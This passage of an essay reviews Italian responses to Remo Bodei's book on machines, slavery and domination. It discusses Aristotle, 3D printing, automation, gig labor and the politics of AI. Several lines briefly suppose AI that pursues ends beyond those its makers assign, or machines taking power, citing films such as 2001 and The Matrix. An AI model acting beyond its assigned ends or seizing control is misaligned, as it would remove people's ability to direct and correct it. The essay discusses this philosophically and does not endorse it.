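Arces, writing for specialists in Roman law, discusses Aristotle alongside the jurist Florentinus, who in the second century AD defined slavery as an institution "against nature". Other jurists assigned it to the law common to all peoples. Romans thus continued to own slaves even though these jurists did not think anyone was a slave by nature. This is a reason to be cautious about how much slavery ever depended on Aristotle's theory.

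From Bodei's chapters on machines, Arces picks out the 3D printer. Chuck Hull built the first one in 1984, and in 2005 Adrian Bowyer invented an open-source version that he said would let the proletariat take back the means of production. Arces calls this a (neo-)Marxian reading and adds that the writer Primo Levi had imagined the device in two stories of 1964, twenty years before Hull. Bodei's argument depends on the fact that a printer needs only a design, whereas Levi's machine, the Mimete, duplicates existing objects.

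The 3D printer joins *logos* to *poiesis*, or making, and Arces reports that Bodei concludes this overcomes the Aristotelian model of the slave's "mere submission" to his lord. Baccelli quotes a bolder sentence from the same page, in which Bodei claims that form now generates matter as well as preceding it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because someone has to load the printer with plastic or metal that someone else has produced.

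Arces does not separate Bowyer's claim, which is about ownership, from Bodei's, which is about the work itself. If a company filled its workshop with printers, kept the designs to itself and paid people to clean the machines, design and execution would be united, but the workers would own no more than before. Arces also leaves out Bodei's claim that companies and states process everyone's data by secret rules.

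Arces thinks AI raises a further problem, because blind thoughts belong to machines without consciousness, while the technology is moving toward machines that have experience and even "consciousness". Bodei was more reserved and attributed both consciousness and creativity only to humans. AI systems have since learned to write fluent prose and prove mathematical theorems, so the human advantage in creativity is smaller than it looked in 2019. The question of machine consciousness is still open.

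Like Bodei, Arces then recalls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The three laws of 1942 require a robot to protect human beings, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Asimov added a fourth in 1985, which Arces says calls for greater caution. But because it places humanity above any individual, it can also justify harming someone in Asimov's fiction. The laws are a strange thing to cite in a book about domination, because a robot that understands orders and may not choose its own ends is in the position of Aristotle's slave.

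Arces nevertheless finds the book hopeful. He detects confidence in chapter VI because Bodei insistently proposes machines as allies of hospitable reason. Borsari's reading of the previous chapter is more anxious. In that chapter, Bodei doubts that *logos* and will are strong enough to resist animal impulses, at a time when people are also transferring both, as algorithms, to devices that decide autonomously. The two readings are compatible, since Bodei could have hoped for machines that feed people while fearing machines that decide for them.

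Arces welcomes the book's open ending. He praises none of its predictions but endorses its refusal to choose between catastrophism and technological fetishism. He takes the ending as an invitation to draw up a new "statute" for dependence on others. This statute would redraw the boundaries between society and work and between culture and time, but he does not say what it should contain. Roman law had detailed rules about when a master was liable for his slave's contracts and wrongs, and a specialist in Roman law could have asked whether those rules suit machines that act for their owners.

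### Leonardo's machines

Baccelli, Henry and Tomasello (2021) is a twenty-page discussion in *Iride* that takes its title from the book. According to the abstract, Baccelli writes about how sixteenth-century Spanish thinkers adapted Aristotle's justification of slavery during a military and spiritual conquest. Federico Tomasello discusses the main challenges and opportunities of the digital revolution in comparison with the industrial one.

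The abstract states Tomasello's subject but not his conclusions. The comparison is still a good test of Bodei's history. Digital machines, like the industrial machines in the book, could free some people from drudgery and make others work harder.

Barbara Henry, a political philosopher at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, wrote nearly half of the discussion. Her title begins "If the Spirit now blows even on the non-living", which echoes the question that Fondazione Pirelli quotes from Bodei's first pages. She writes about Leonardo da Vinci's *scientia machinale* (science of machines) and argues that tools have mediated symbolically between the material and the immaterial throughout human history, long before cybernetics.

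The steps of such an argument are clearer in a later essay that does not mention Bodei. In *La nozione di 'macchina'*, Henry objects to the common story that the digital revolution suddenly changed everything. That revolution followed from cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener defined as the study of communication and control in animals and machines. Animals and machines are both systems with a material side and an abstract side. Technology began to lose some of its material bulk with cybernetics, but in Henry's view the physical constraints multiplied instead of disappearing.

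Leonardo appeals to her because he kept the two sides together. He held that ideas that have not passed through the senses are vain, but also that no inquiry is a true science without mathematical demonstration. He thought a painting begins in the painter's mind and cannot reach perfection without the work of the hands. As a young man in Verrocchio's workshop, he handled the equipment used to make the copper sphere on top of Florence's cathedral and lift it into place, including concave mirrors for soldering the plates and the cranes that Brunelleschi had left behind.

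Henry draws on such cases to define a machine as a composite artifact that has meaning only within a human setting that gives it a purpose. In this respect, the most elaborate device resembles a prehistoric hand axe. Leonardo himself divided machines mainly into machines of peace and machines of war, a distinction Henry calls fundamentally political.

If Henry is right, Bodei's claim that reason has "emigrated" outside living bodies needs restating. Tools have embodied some reasoning since the hand axe, and that reasoning is no more disembodied now, since algorithms run on hardware that people have to build and power. Bodei could accept this and still hold that machines are acquiring deliberation as well as calculation. A crane embodies its designer's reasoning but does not choose which stone to lift. Henry's definition is hard to apply to the AI Bodei imagines, which goes beyond the ends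 its makers assign, because it is unclear how such a machine would get its purposes from a human setting.

In *Tempi della vita, tempi del lavoro all'epoca della rivoluzione cibernetico-digitale*, an article in a labor-law journal, Henry (2021) disagrees with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi compares people today, who can no longer separate the analog from the digital, to mangroves, which live in water that is neither clearly fresh nor clearly salt. Henry thinks this picture underrates the resistance of bodies and matter. She also stresses inequalities of power, since a few companies in near-monopoly conditions run platforms that both connect and control people, businesses and regions.

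The main risk she describes is that people will hand themselves and future generations over to automatic systems that learn. Managers, citizens and workers might then be unable to take their choices back from these systems without enormous losses. She does not discuss Bodei in this article either, but her worry is close to his fear that people will lose their freedom without any revolt of the machines. Her worry also extends to the owners, whom Arces omits.

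### Machines together with slaves

Baccelli makes the most practical use of the book, in a talk he gave at a school of political education in September 2020 and revised in October. He traces the dream of freedom from labor, starting with Aristotle's shuttles that weave by themselves. In 1880, the socialist Paul Lafargue thought machines had already made it possible. Hannah Arendt disagreed in the 1950s, arguing that labor remains a compulsion even when automation removes the effort, and that only the use of servants can eliminate "the burden of biological life".

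This is a harsher Arendt than the one to whom Rigotti compared Bodei. Baccelli then asks whether information technology has finally solved her problem.

The optimistic answer comes from Giovanni Mari's *Libertà nel lavoro* ("Freedom in Work"), which il Mulino also published in 2019. Mari describes the "smart factory", where networked machines communicate with one another and with workers. Specifying an object there already makes it, so work becomes a performative speech act, an utterance that, like a promise, does something by being said. The old opposition between manual and intellectual labor disappears. Mari also argues on economic grounds that profit in such a factory depends on the creativity and responsibility of employees, so managers cannot extend surveillance beyond a certain point without destroying what they profit from. He concludes that self-realization at work, once the privilege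 of a Renaissance artist like Benvenuto Cellini, could become a right for masses of people.

Baccelli uses Bodei's pages on the 3D printer to support Mari's description of the technology, but doubts Mari's conclusion. Mari's new social pact would suit knowledge workers and seems to exclude poorly paid and gig workers, even though they too depend on digital platforms. Baccelli also sees a risk that talk of personal involvement will provide ideological cover for subordination. He notes that Mari himself wants workers to organize, because they will not automatically become free in the smart factory.

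The pandemic had offered little evidence of freedom at work. Millions of people had to keep working in hospitals, warehouses and slaughterhouses, or in the fields under conditions that Baccelli calls close to slavery. Remote work ranged from the mildly alienating routine of university teachers like Baccelli to work he could not distinguish from old-fashioned piecework at home.

Baccelli then argues that if machines replace a large share of jobs, the market left to itself could produce devastating unemployment and a very unequal division between working time and empty time. A basic income might compensate people for lost wages, but it would not replace the part that work plays in forming a person. Here Baccelli relies on Bodei's question about identity without painful obstacles. His examples of exposed sectors range from manufacturing and restaurants to education and the courts, and AI has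 since moved quickly into programming and research as well.

Baccelli also asks whether machines might take power, illustrating the idea with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Spielberg's *A.I.* and *The Matrix*. He is more worried about servile labor. He argues that automation in what Bodei calls the "luckier" parts of the planet is compatible with more of it, both in poorer countries and among the delivery riders and immigrant farmhands of rich ones. He sees a danger that Arendt's "regressive utopia" will come true "with machines and with slaves". The phrase is harsh on Arendt, who was explaining the role of slaves in antiquity and did not propose reviving slavery.

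Baccelli's conclusion contradicts a premise shared by Aristotle and the thought experiment in chapter VI, that sufficiently capable tools would end the need to command other people. An employer compares the price of a machine with the price of a worker, so very cheap, unprotected workers can keep their jobs for a long time. Bodei himself gives the example of cotton, where machines in the mills increased demand for the crop that slaves picked. Baccelli does not present his argument as an objection to Bodei, whose chapters on industry support it, but it is the most serious difficulty that any of these readers raises for the hope in chapter VI.

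Bodei and Baccelli also disagree about remedies. Bodei closes with exercises for individuals, whereas Baccelli looks for a collective agent. Baccelli mentions Thomas Piketty's European wealth tax and proposals for workers' participation, but thinks good proposals are useless without people able to fight for them. The twentieth-century factory gathered workers with similar tasks in one place, whereas subcontracting and flexible contracts now divide even those who share a building. Baccelli wants unions and a political party to reunite them and wonders whether digital networks could help, as struggles in logistics suggest. He admits a circularity, which he calls "Marx's paradox", in that a class needs organization to fight but becomes a class only by fighting.

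### The book since generative AI

Italian critics who object to Bodei's treatment of AI itself are hard to find. Arces and Baccelli mostly report or borrow what he wrote about it, and the sharper objections concern Aristotle, animals and dignity. Italian writing that revisits the book since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is just as hard to find.

One possible case is a synopsis that Sapienza University of Rome seems to have posted in July 2025, but the text is undated and does not mention generative AI. It focuses on the factory and quotes Simone Weil on assembly-line movements that had to be faster than thought and so prevented reflection and even daydreaming. It ends with the classicist Luciano Canfora's view that the almost superhuman courage of the slaves who rebelled can still feed a modern thirst for justice, which is closer to Baccelli's politics than to Bodei's exercises in silence.

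The online magazine *Terzogiornale* cited Bodei in an article on the 2023 Italian Tech Week in Turin. The writer attacks the newspaper *la Repubblica* and its publisher for giving OpenAI's Sam Altman and Airbnb's Brian Chesky a stage with nobody to contradict them. In the writer's view, this celebrated what Bodei called "absolute domination over people".

The article names no work of Bodei's, and the origin of the phrase is uncertain. Bodei uses the words "absolute dominion" in a passage of the book that Borsari quotes, but there he is asking about humanity and other living things. If the writer had that passage in mind, he or she has turned it into a remark about technology companies and their users.

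The complaint is close to Bodei's concern about a few people controlling secret rules. According to Terzogiornale, framing the debate as humans against machines helps the owners, who can then reassure everyone that there is a programmer behind each algorithm. The writer thinks the conflict that matters is between the few groups who calculate and the multitudes they calculate, and wants workers and professionals to bargain over how AI systems are built and to bring data under social control. Bodei proposed lifelong education, but even Sapienza's admiring synopsis concedes that this may not be enough against so much data.
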